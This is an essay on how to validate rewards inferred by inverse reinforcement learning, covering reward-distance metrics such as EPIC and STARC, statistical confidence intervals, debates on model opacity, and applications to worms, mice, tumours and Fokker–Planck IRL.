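Robot benchmarks check an inferred reward indirectly, by scoring the policy it produces, as Wei and colleagues did with BM-IRL. This suits an engineer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator, but Skalse and Abate point out that a scientist needs the demonstrator's real preferences. A high score is poor evidence that a method has found them. The agent at the door may dislike going but trust the door to work, or like going but doubt that it will. Both explanations give exactly the same policy and therefore the same score, although at most one is right.

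*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

They also tested learned rewards in a maze where a point mass has to get round a wall to reach a goal. One network learned from the true reward values, one from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and two from demonstrations by adversarial IRL, which trains a policy alongside the reward. Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. These are the returns under the true reward, where higher is better:

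| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | none | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | none | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The adversarial IRL rewards look nearly perfect when judged by the policies trained alongside them, but a new policy trained on either reward fails badly, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable only for the movements the first policy made. A policy's performance can also make a correct reward look bad. In the last column, where the wall was moved, the policy trained on the true reward did worse than the one trained on the reward learned from comparisons.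 The true reward can't be wrong, so the difference must come from the training.

### Simulated agents with known answers

The easiest first check is to run the method on a simulated agent, because the researcher chooses the agent's reward and beliefs and can see whether the method recovers them. Herman and colleagues treat the reward, the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. A test should score each one separately, because an error in one could mask an error in another.

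Kwon and colleagues' simulated agents all satisfied their method's assumptions. Agents that break them are a more useful test. Suppose an agent cares only about which state it is in and prefers B to A by 2.93. It believes the door to B opens one time in ten, but the door always opens. When the agent is in A, it will choose to go to B 80 per cent of the time. A method that assumes the agent's beliefs match the true dynamics will infer a preference of 1.54, about half the real one.

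Skalse and Abate list other departures worth simulating. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, so their impatience depends on how far away the reward is, and they are often sensitive to risk. A wrong assumption about which options the agent had can also be catastrophic. Simulations can't cover every way a real animal might depart from the model, but each one gives an estimate of how much a particular departure would matter.

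### Repeated fits

The next step is to fit the real data several times, with different random seeds and network sizes. If the inferred reward changes in ways that matter, the data alone don't determine which explanation is found. The result also depends on the training if it changes with the seed, or on the architecture if it changes with the network size.

Agreement between learned rewards is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different techniques, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This holds only if the techniques don't share a source of error. In Herman's toy problem, the two-stage method gave consistent answers only because it used a default value for missing data, so SERD's two conflicting answers were more informative.

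A finished reward should also be able to train a new policy, as in the maze. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied how rewards learned from preferences fail this test. The severity of the failures could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) had better results with hand-specified rewards corrected using feedback. New policies trained on these rewards with new seeds did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair, so the test should also cover longer training.

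### Held-out choices

A network that has memorised its demonstrations will predict new choices badly. Researchers can detect this by holding out whole trajectories, or all the data from some animals, rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps in a trajectory are too similar to give a fair test.

The prediction score needs a baseline, and a good one is a plain classifier that predicts the action from the state without any reward or dynamics. With enough data, no IRL model can predict better than this classifier. If the IRL model does clearly worse, one of its restrictions is probably wrong. Perhaps the reward depends on more than the state, or the agent's beliefs differ from the true dynamics. If the IRL model does equally well, its restrictions are compatible with the behaviour. With little data it may do better, which is some evidence that the restrictions are useful. But no number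 of held-out choices from the same environment can separate explanations that give the same policy.

### Behaviour after a change

Changing the environment can distinguish the two agents. Suppose an experimenter locks the door and the agent knows it. Out of 50 choices in A, the agent that dislikes going will try the door about 20 times and the agent that likes going about 31 times. Each count typically varies by 3 or 4 by chance. An afternoon of such choices could show which agent it is, even though no amount of data with the door open could.

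However, the agent must already know about the lock. An agent that dislikes going and is still learning about the lock will pass through 31 on its way down from 40 to 20, and could be mistaken for the other kind. The experimenter should wait until the behaviour stops changing.

Some changes are much less informative. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) considered a soft-optimal agent that loses one of its options while the dynamics stay the same. Every reward that explained its earlier choices under those dynamics predicts the same new choices. If a hospital ran out of a drug, the clinicians' response would therefore test the choice model and the assumed dynamics, but it couldn't show which of those rewards was theirs.

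### When two different-looking rewards are the same

Simulated agents and repeated fits both require comparing two rewards. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because scaling and shaping change the numbers without changing which policies are better. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both. It first replaces each reward with an adjusted version:

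$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random without regard to the dynamics. The average cancels anything that shaping adds to the first term. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for exact opposites.

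In the maze, the reward learned from reward values was at a distance of 0.03 from the true reward, and the one learned from comparisons was at 0.06. The adversarial IRL rewards were at 0.40 and 0.89. The distances predicted which rewards would train good policies, even when the wall was moved.

The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the set of transitions used. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it is higher at a remote spot than at the goal. Measured on an expert's movements, its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, because the expert never goes near that spot. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mixing in random movements raised the distance to 0.40, revealing a problem that someone with only expert demonstrations would have missed.

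Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that take the dynamics into account. One version adjusts each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of any fixed policy, such as choosing at random, without an entropy bonus. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. With the usual straight-line distance, the answer lies between 0 and 2.

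The door gives an example. Take the reward of the agent that dislikes going but trusts the door, and compare it with the trivial reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, under which the agent wants to do exactly what it does. If the door always opens, choosing at random under the first reward is worth −9.163 from A and −7.163 from B. The adjusted reward for going from A is then

$$-2.023+9.163+0.9\times(-7.163)=0.693$$

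The same calculation for every entry, with the door open and with it locked, gives:

| Action | Dislikes going | Trivial | Both, adjusted for an open door | Dislikes going, adjusted for a locked door | Trivial, adjusted for a locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A | −2.02 | −0.22 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
| Stay in A | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0.21 | −0.69 |
| Stay in B | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.69 |
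| Go from B | 0.39 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0.21 | −0.69 |

Going from B is the best entry in the table under one of the original rewards and the joint worst under the other. With an open door the two rewards are equivalent, and the STARC distance is 0. With a locked door they are exact opposites once scaled to the same size, and the distance is 2. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the result of going from A changes. When the door is open, it leads to B, and the difference in value between the two states makes up for the difference in reward. When the door is locked, it no longer leads to B, so nothing offsets the difference in reward.

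EPIC's formula doesn't include the dynamics, but they can affect the result through the set of transitions used. For these two rewards, EPIC gives 0 if the set contains only transitions that are possible when the door is open, and 0.78 if every combination of state, action and next state has equal weight.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other is small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC lacks this guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC.

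Estimates of the distance between rewards are rougher in continuous environments. On the Reacher robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy. The distance should have been 0 but came out at 0.90, probably because the sampling noise adds up instead of cancelling. A reward with a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The rewards were ranked correctly, but a researcher who saw 0.90 on its own could easily conclude that two equivalent rewards were different. Measuring a reward against its own shaped copy first would show how much of the distance is noise.

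Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on dynamics as a meaningful limitation, because their method needs only samples from the environment. That is fair for a simulator, but with a hospital archive, most of the samples would have to come from a learned dynamics model, which may be wrong. Two joint fits may also contain different beliefs about the dynamics, so neither fit's dynamics are a neutral basis for comparing the rewards. It would be safer to compare the choices each complete model predicts after a specified change.

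### Confidence intervals without the true reward

A researcher can use the trivial reward, $\log\pi$, to estimate how much better one policy is than another under the agent's real reward, without finding that reward. Van der Laan and colleagues proved that, if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both rewards. Switching between rewards that explain the behaviour shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the difference.

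Flexible estimates are usually biased, so van der Laan and colleagues add corrections. For a policy $\pi$, with $\hat\mu$ as the estimated policy of the observed agent, their estimate is

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[\hat V(s_0)\big]+\operatorname{mean}\Big[w(s)\tfrac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\mu(a|s)}\big(\log\hat\mu(a|s)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big]+\operatorname{mean}\Big[w(s)\Big(\tfrac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\mu(a|s)}-1\Big)\Big]$$

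The first term is the direct estimate. The second measures how far the recorded steps depart from the Bellman equation, with weights $w$ that are larger for states $\pi$ would visit often. The third corrects for errors in $\hat\mu$. The spread of these quantities across trajectories gives a confidence interval.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the corrections reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy. Without them, the bias grew with more data. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of runs for the fixed policy and 94 per cent for a policy that adapts to the reward. With 2,500 trajectories, the figure for the adaptive policy was 90 per cent. These tests used flexible statistical regressions, so they don't show how well the intervals would work with neural networks.

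van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987, and asked what would happen if no one could see a doctor in the first three days. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the (discounted) number of visits per episode fell by 0.225, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251. The value of the workers' behaviour rose by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455.

The value leaves out the entropy bonus, which in the economists' version of the model represents unrecorded reasons for a choice, such as an unusually bad cough. With the bonus included, a soft-optimal agent can never gain from losing an option, so the value does not show that the ban made workers better off.

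The intervals are also calculated as if the discount factor were known. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 changed the difference in value only slightly, from 0.383 to 0.409. To estimate the rewards themselves, van der Laan and colleagues fixed the reward for working without a visit at zero. With the same increase in the discount factor, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit rose from 0.18, with an interval that included zero, to 0.86, with an interval that did not. Anyone who reports such a reward should repeat the analysis with several discount factors.

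Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly an estimate of the whole reward function can improve. They first choose, from all the rewards that explain the behaviour, the one with the smallest average square over the expert's states and actions. This convention makes the target unique, but the agent's real reward may be another of the rewards that explain the behaviour.

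With $N$ recorded steps and $d$ numbers describing the state, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the $Q$ function is. They prove that a suitable neural network can achieve this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can beat it in the worst case. For $\beta=2$ and a two-number state, ten times the data divides the squared error by about 4.6. For an 11-number state, like Hopper's, it divides the error by only about 1.8. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

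Both papers assume that the agent is soft-optimal, with a known discount factor and a finite set of actions, each with a probability above some minimum. Belomestny and colleagues also assume a known level of randomness in the agent's choices and an environment whose state soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. Their basic result uses the exact dynamics, and estimating the dynamics instead adds a term to the error bound with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million at $\gamma=0.99$. van der Laan and colleagues estimate the dynamics from the data and account for the resulting error, but they assume that any state can follow any other after any action, which isn't true of a deterministic robot.

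The more serious assumption for a biologist is that the agent plans with the true dynamics. Suppose the door always opens but the agent believes it opens half the time, and its real reward is the one that favors going. Under that reward, moving to B and staying there is worth 14.8 more than staying in A forever, but under the trivial reward the difference is 13.9. As the data increase, the confidence interval will narrow around 13.9 and exclude the correct value, 14.8.

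## Does opacity make a finding less credible as science?

Researchers can test an inferred reward on simulated agents, held-out choices and changed environments without reading a single weight. Huang and colleagues nevertheless hold that a model nobody can interpret is less credible as science. They say so only briefly, but the claim seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. A science of behaviour looks for the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
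2. Other scientists must be able to inspect and criticise a proposed mechanism.
3. Nobody can inspect a deep network in this way.
4. A reward inferred with deep networks therefore deserves less belief than one inferred with a readable model.

Huang and colleagues cite only one method for the complaint, SERD, and it contains no neural network. The argument may still be sound, but it would have to be about a different method.

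How much opacity should lower our confidence in a finding depends largely on which errors get past the outside checks. Suppose that 30 per cent of inferred rewards are wrong, that outside checks catch half of the wrong ones, and that reading the model would catch half of the rest. Correct rewards always pass. A reward that passes the outside checks is then wrong with probability 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent. If someone also reads the model and finds nothing amiss, the figure falls to about 10 per cent, so opacity leaves the chance of error eight percentage points higher. If reading can't reveal the remaining errors, opacity makes no difference.

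### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that people can't follow deep networks, and argues for building readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The models she considers readable usually have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, or have to obey known facts about the subject.

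Rudin's main objection to explanations is that they can't be fully faithful. If a simple explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that matches the model's predictions 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even where it matches, it may rely on different variables. Suppose a model predicts re-offending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation based on race could mimic the predictions well even though the model never uses race. Similarly, a decision tree fitted to a worm's reward network might assign higher reward to warmer temperatures when the network had used the rate of warming.

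Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The commercial program COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict re-offending, but three rules about age and past crimes predict it equally well.

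Rudin's claim about accuracy seems to me the strongest part of her case for a biologist. It mostly concerns data whose variables already mean something, such as a worm's temperature or a mouse's place in a maze. It is less convincing for raw video.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. It predicts that few opaque models would pass. Rudin doesn't extend the rule to all of science, though. She accepts opaque models for exploring data, for instance to find out what accuracy is possible. She also separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and her paper is about the first. A model of a worm's preferences can be easy to read and still describe them incorrectly.

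### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that belief in a result can be justified without inspecting the process that produced it. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Most computer simulations are opaque in this sense, because no human could survey every step. If opacity were a reason to withhold belief, scientists would have to stop trusting simulations in general.

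Their alternative comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable in this way:

- Verification shows that the program solves the equations it should, and validation shows that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis shows that differently built models agree.
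- A history of successes and failures shows how similar simulations have done.
- Expert judgement can help, though they regard it as weak evidence by itself.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require further proof that the process is reliable, so on their view a researcher who relies on a validation test must also have reasons to trust the test. They were writing about simulations, but Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view to algorithms more generally.

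A joint model can only partly meet this standard. Researchers can check its dynamics against recorded transitions, but they have no measured reward to compare with the inferred one. Most reported successes come from simulated agents, which usually behave as the method assumes.

So the reply works well for the dynamics and poorly for the reward. But a reward stored in a readable table has no better record of success. The reply is weak there because it is hard to measure what an animal wants, and replacing the network with a table doesn't change that.

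### Connecting the model to the world

Sullivan replies differently in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She grants that scientists want to understand phenomena, but denies that a model's opacity is the main thing that prevents them from doing so.

One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Nobody has to follow each move to learn from this that mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers had to study real people to learn whether such preferences did segregate real cities, and they only did so many years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty".

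She then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, apparently because doctors test for that at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to run tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming, which has nothing to do with those hormones.

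The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks were equally opaque. The link is also hard to establish without looking inside a network at all, since someone has to discover that the network responds to grooming. Sullivan thinks saliency maps are enough for this, and mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Rudin is less impressed by such maps, and shows an image of a dog for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

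Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, concedes more to the critics. She argues that a model needs stronger outside validation and more transparency when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm. On this view, if hospitals are going to act on the results, a network that infers clinicians' goals should meet a higher standard than one that infers worms' preferences.

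The debate has since moved to what kind of model a network is. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares networks to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their subject. Jensen (2026) challenges this account in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* and treats networks as phenomenological models, which capture the pattern in the data without describing what produces it.

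That description suits a policy network, but IRL is meant to do more. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrast phenomenological descriptions of behaviour with mechanistic ones, and they count the strategy they inferred for worms as mechanistic. A researcher could instead present the reward only as a compact summary of behaviour. Opacity would then matter much less, but the finding would no longer be about what the animal wants.

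### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C and placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. They used three temperature ranges, centred on 17, 20 and 23°C, and tracked the worms for an hour. Their model is

$$\pi(s'|s)\propto P(s'|s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

Here $s$ is the temperature a worm feels and how fast that temperature is changing, $P$ is the hand-written model of unsteered movement, and $v$ is the value of each state. The study used no neural network; it stored $v$ in a table and added a penalty that kept neighbouring entries similar.

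A plot of $e^{v}$ for fed worms showed two bands. The diagonal band meant that worms colder than 20°C favoured warming up and warmer worms favoured cooling down. The horizontal band meant that worms also tended to stay at a constant temperature.

The team tested this result in several ways. The method recovered a known value function from artificial data. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone. Both bands were stronger in the real tracks than in 1,000 scrambled versions of them. The team also bred worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature. The diagonal band disappeared, and these worms moved toward the cold. Removing AWC, another type of temperature-sensing neuron, did not have these effects.

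I find the neuron experiment the most convincing because it connects a feature of the inferred function to a sensor that biologists had already studied. The plot helped too, since the team could see a diagonal in it and ask which neuron was responsible. But the plot was easy to read because the state had only two numbers. A neural network with the same two inputs would give an equally clear plot, however hard its weights were to interpret.

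Neither the plot nor the neurons rule out a mistake about unsteered movement. Suppose the true unsteered movement is proportional to $P(s'|s)\,e^{b(s')}$, where $b$ is a drift the team didn't include. Then the values $v-b$ fit the worms' tracks exactly as well as $v$ did without the drift. If $b$ is 0.5 in cold states and zero elsewhere, the odds that a worm enters the cold without steering are 1.65 times what the team assumed, and the table overstates the value of cold by 0.5. The worms without AFD neurons looked as if they preferred the cold, but a drift of this kind could produce the same tracks.

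### Mice in a labyrinth

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed mice that explored a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at the end of one passage. Another ten were not thirsty, and their maze had no water. The researchers supplied the transition table, which is easy for a maze, and wrote the reward at time $t$ as

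$$r_t(s)=\sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map that assigns a reward to every place in the maze. The weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ change slowly, so a mouse can lose interest in one goal as it gains interest in another. With two maps and trips of about 20 steps, the model has 294 numbers to learn, compared with 2,540 if it had to learn a separate reward for every place at every step.

For the thirsty mice, one map peaked at the water and the other at the entrance. After about six seconds, the entrance became more rewarding than the water. For the other mice, the model assigned no special reward to the place where the water would have been, and a map that rewarded many places in the maze replaced the water map. This is a useful outside check because the experimenters knew where the water was but did not give the method that information.

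The model also predicted held-out trips much better than an IRL method with a deep reward network. But the deep network's reward couldn't change over time, and a simpler non-deep method with the same limitation also did much worse than the model. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of letting rewards change over time, but gives little evidence about whether readable models predict better than deep networks.

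The analysis covered only trips that a clustering program had judged to be similar. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) were much less selective with the thirsty mice's recordings, using 238 segments of 500 steps each. In their model, SWIRL, the mouse switches abruptly between hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been.

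SWIRL found three modes, for water, home and exploring. In the exploring mode, it assigned a mouse already at the water more reward for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4). This makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. In a simulated grid with a similar rule, only the full version of SWIRL recovered the true rewards accurately. For the real mice, Ke and colleagues present maps from a version with a shorter memory, although versions with a longer memory predicted held-out behaviour even better. They kept the shorter memory because the longer one divided the recordings into almost the same modes.

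So two readable models of the same mice differ on whether goals fade gradually or switch abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also favours abrupt switches, based on several animal datasets. Each model's assumption is clear, but reading the models can't show which assumption is right, so the researchers compared their predictions. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) infers which goal is active using a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The network replaces the hand-chosen memory length, which removes an arbitrary choice but makes part of the model harder to read.

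Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine in mice wandering an empty arena. They treated the current behaviour, such as sniffing or grooming, as the state and the next behaviour as the action. The action therefore determines the next state, so there are no dynamics to learn. Across five modes, the correlations with dopamine were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04. The strongest accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation. But dopamine is thought to track the difference between actual and expected reward, so even a perfect reward map might correlate poorly with it.

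How researchers prepare the data can matter as much as the model. In the arena, adding memory to the reward made predictions worse, but the team suspects that merging repeated behaviours and dropping the rarer ones hid the effect of the mice's recent history. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) studies freely moving mice without first reducing the problem to a small set of states. It checks its recovered rewards only in the discrete experiments, because one of the values it needs is too hard to compute elsewhere.

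### Tumours as decision-makers

Kalantari, Nelson and Chia (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Advancing Cancer Research*, treat the series of genetic changes that leads to cancer as a series of decisions. Their demonstrations come from the DNA of patients' tumours. Since tumours may develop along several routes, a Bayesian model infers both the rewards and the number of reward functions from the data. They report that the method gives "interpretable and intuitive insights" into how cancer progresses.

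That is a claim about readability, and intuitive accounts of cancer can be wrong. The demonstrations also need scrutiny. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* (2024), which proposes IRL for studying individual cancer cells, warns that endpoint measurements alone aren't enough, because IRL needs a sequence of states and actions. A worm's track records such a sequence directly, but years of mutation in a tumour have to be reconstructed from a sample, so an error in the order of mutations would become an error in the reward.

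It is also less obvious what the reward would be for a cell than for a worm, which has neurons that could represent how good a temperature is. Mutations that help a cell survive become more common without any cell preferring them, and the result can look like a sequence of good decisions. The inferred reward may then describe natural selection, which is worth knowing about but is a different mechanism from wanting something.

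### How much these studies tested opacity

| Study | Dynamics | Reward or value | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, worms | Written by hand | Table over two variables | Held-out movement, removal of neurons |
| Ashwood and colleagues, mice | Supplied by the researchers | Sum of goal maps | Held-out trips, known location of water |
| Ke and colleagues, mice | Known from the maze or the coding of behaviour | Separate table for each mode | Simulations, held-out behaviour, dopamine |
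| Kalantari and colleagues, tumours | Steps are genetic changes | Bayesian model with an open number of rewards | Interpretable account of progression |

None of the four studies used neural networks to learn both the dynamics and the reward. BM-IRL does, but it was tested on simulated robots. Biology therefore offers very little evidence so far on whether opacity makes such findings less credible. In the worm and mouse studies, readable maps suggested what to look for, but most of the support for the findings came from predictions and experiments. The tumour study relies more on readability, and I would trust it least of the four.

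### What full transparency would leave unsolved

Suppose someone replaced the worm table with a network, and a perfect tool then explained every weight in it. Three different faults that people call opacity would fare differently:

| Fault | Example in worms | Would full transparency remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable parameters | Nobody can tell whether the value depends on temperature or its rate of change | Yes | Fewer inputs, so that people can plot the function |
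| Non-identifiable quantities | A liking for cold and an unsteered drift towards it fit the same tracks | No | Measuring how worms move when they can't sense temperature |
| Weak generalisation | The model gives values for temperatures the worms never visited | No, though the guesswork may be easier to spot | Recordings at those temperatures |

Transparency can still help indirectly with generalisation. Rudin's team found faults in the grid data by reading their models, and a biologist might notice that a network assigns a high value to a temperature that kills worms. As with Herman's forest tables, this works only where the reader already knows something about the right answer. In the case of the drift, a reader would notice nothing odd, because both explanations are simple and biologically plausible.

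Huang and colleagues propose a physical constraint that reduces non-identifiability by ruling out some pairs of dynamics and reward. The constraint could do the same for a network that nobody can interpret.

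## Do physics-based or readable models earn more trust?

Fokker–Planck inverse reinforcement learning (FP-IRL), developed by Huang and colleagues, estimates the dynamics and the reward together. It assumes that agents move according to an equation physicists use for particles drifting and jittering in a liquid. With this constraint, the method returns one answer, where a pair of flexible networks could return many. That answer can still be wrong if the agents don't move as the equation assumes.

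### A particle on a landscape

FP-IRL treats an agent's state and action as the coordinates of a single point, $x=(s,a)$. For a migrating cancer cell, the point has four coordinates: two for velocity and one each for the levels of the enzymes ERK and Akt. Under a fixed policy, the point moves with probability

$$T_{MP}(s',a'|s,a)=\pi(a'|s')\,T(s'|s,a)$$

In words, the dynamics determine the new state, and the agent then chooses an action for that state.

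Huang and colleagues next assume that the point moves like a particle on a landscape whose height is the potential $\psi$:

$$dX=-\nabla\psi(X)\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\,dW$$

The particle slides downhill while random kicks $dW$ knock it about, and a larger $\beta$ means weaker kicks. Over a short time $\Delta t$, the particle's new position follows a normal distribution centred on $x-\nabla\psi(x)\Delta t$, with a variance of $2\Delta t/\beta$ in every direction. For a whole population with density $p$, the Fokker–Planck equation gives the change over time:

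$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\psi)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla^2p$$

The first term on the right moves the population downhill and the second spreads it out. The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate from the recordings how densely the agents fill each part of the space at each time.
2. Find the potential that best explains how this density changes. The potential is a weighted sum of smooth curves on a grid, and a least-squares fit gives the weights. A stepwise regression then drops the terms that matter least.
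3. Assume that the potential is the negative value function, $\psi(s,a)=-Q(s,a)$.
4. Calculate everything else by formula. The policy is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, the dynamics come from averaging the particle's step over the next action, and the reward is

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

SERD and BM-IRL have to keep updating a policy as the reward changes. FP-IRL avoids these repeated updates, and its experiments ran on single CPU nodes.

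### Is the potential a value function?

Step 3 is a conjecture, and everything FP-IRL infers about the agent's reward depends on it. Huang and colleagues support it partly with a theorem by Jordan and colleagues, which shows that a population following the Fokker–Planck equation in effect takes small steps that lower its free energy. Free energy here is the population's average potential minus $1/\beta$ times its entropy. Reward-seeking agents move towards states of high value, so value looks like the negative of a potential.

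The other support is the density the population eventually settles into, which is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\psi)$. Within any one state, actions therefore occur in proportion to $\exp(-\beta\psi(s,a))$, which has the same form as the soft-optimal policy if $-\psi$ is $Q$.

The analogy with free energy fails in some simple cases. If an animal has one meal left, worth 1, the value of its state is 1 before it eats and 0 afterwards, so value falls even though the animal acted perfectly. Without an entropy bonus, the Bellman equation implies that value rises on average only when the immediate reward is less than $(1-\gamma)$ times the current value. This example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only agents that follow Fokker–Planck dynamics, but the conjecture was supposed to be motivated by a general tendency for value to rise, and that tendency doesn't exist.

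The conjecture can also cause the environment's effects to be mistaken for the agent's preferences, because it implies that the state itself drifts towards higher $Q$. If a river carries swimmers towards a waterfall, the fitted potential falls in that direction, and FP-IRL infers that the swimmers place a high value on being near the waterfall.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes a related error in some probabilistic treatments of control. They in effect let the agent influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, which can produce disastrous policies. Holding the dynamics fixed corrects the error, but FP-IRL can't do this because its dynamics and values come from the same potential.

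### Two rules for the next action

There is a further problem, which Huang and colleagues don't discuss in the 2023 paper but which follows from their formulas. The policy formula makes the next action depend only on the new state. The particle's step, however, covers the action coordinate too, and gives

$$a'\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(a+\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\Delta t,\ \frac{2\Delta t}{\beta}\Big)$$

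Here the next action starts from the previous action $a$ and doesn't depend on the new state $s'$ at all.

The two rules give very different predictions for a single enzyme with $Q=-a^2/2$, $\beta=1$ and $\Delta t=0.1$, in a cell whose current level is 2. Under the particle rule, the next level has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so it has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of falling below zero. Under the policy, the next level has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that chance is one half. Shorter steps widen the disagreement because the particle moves even less in each one.

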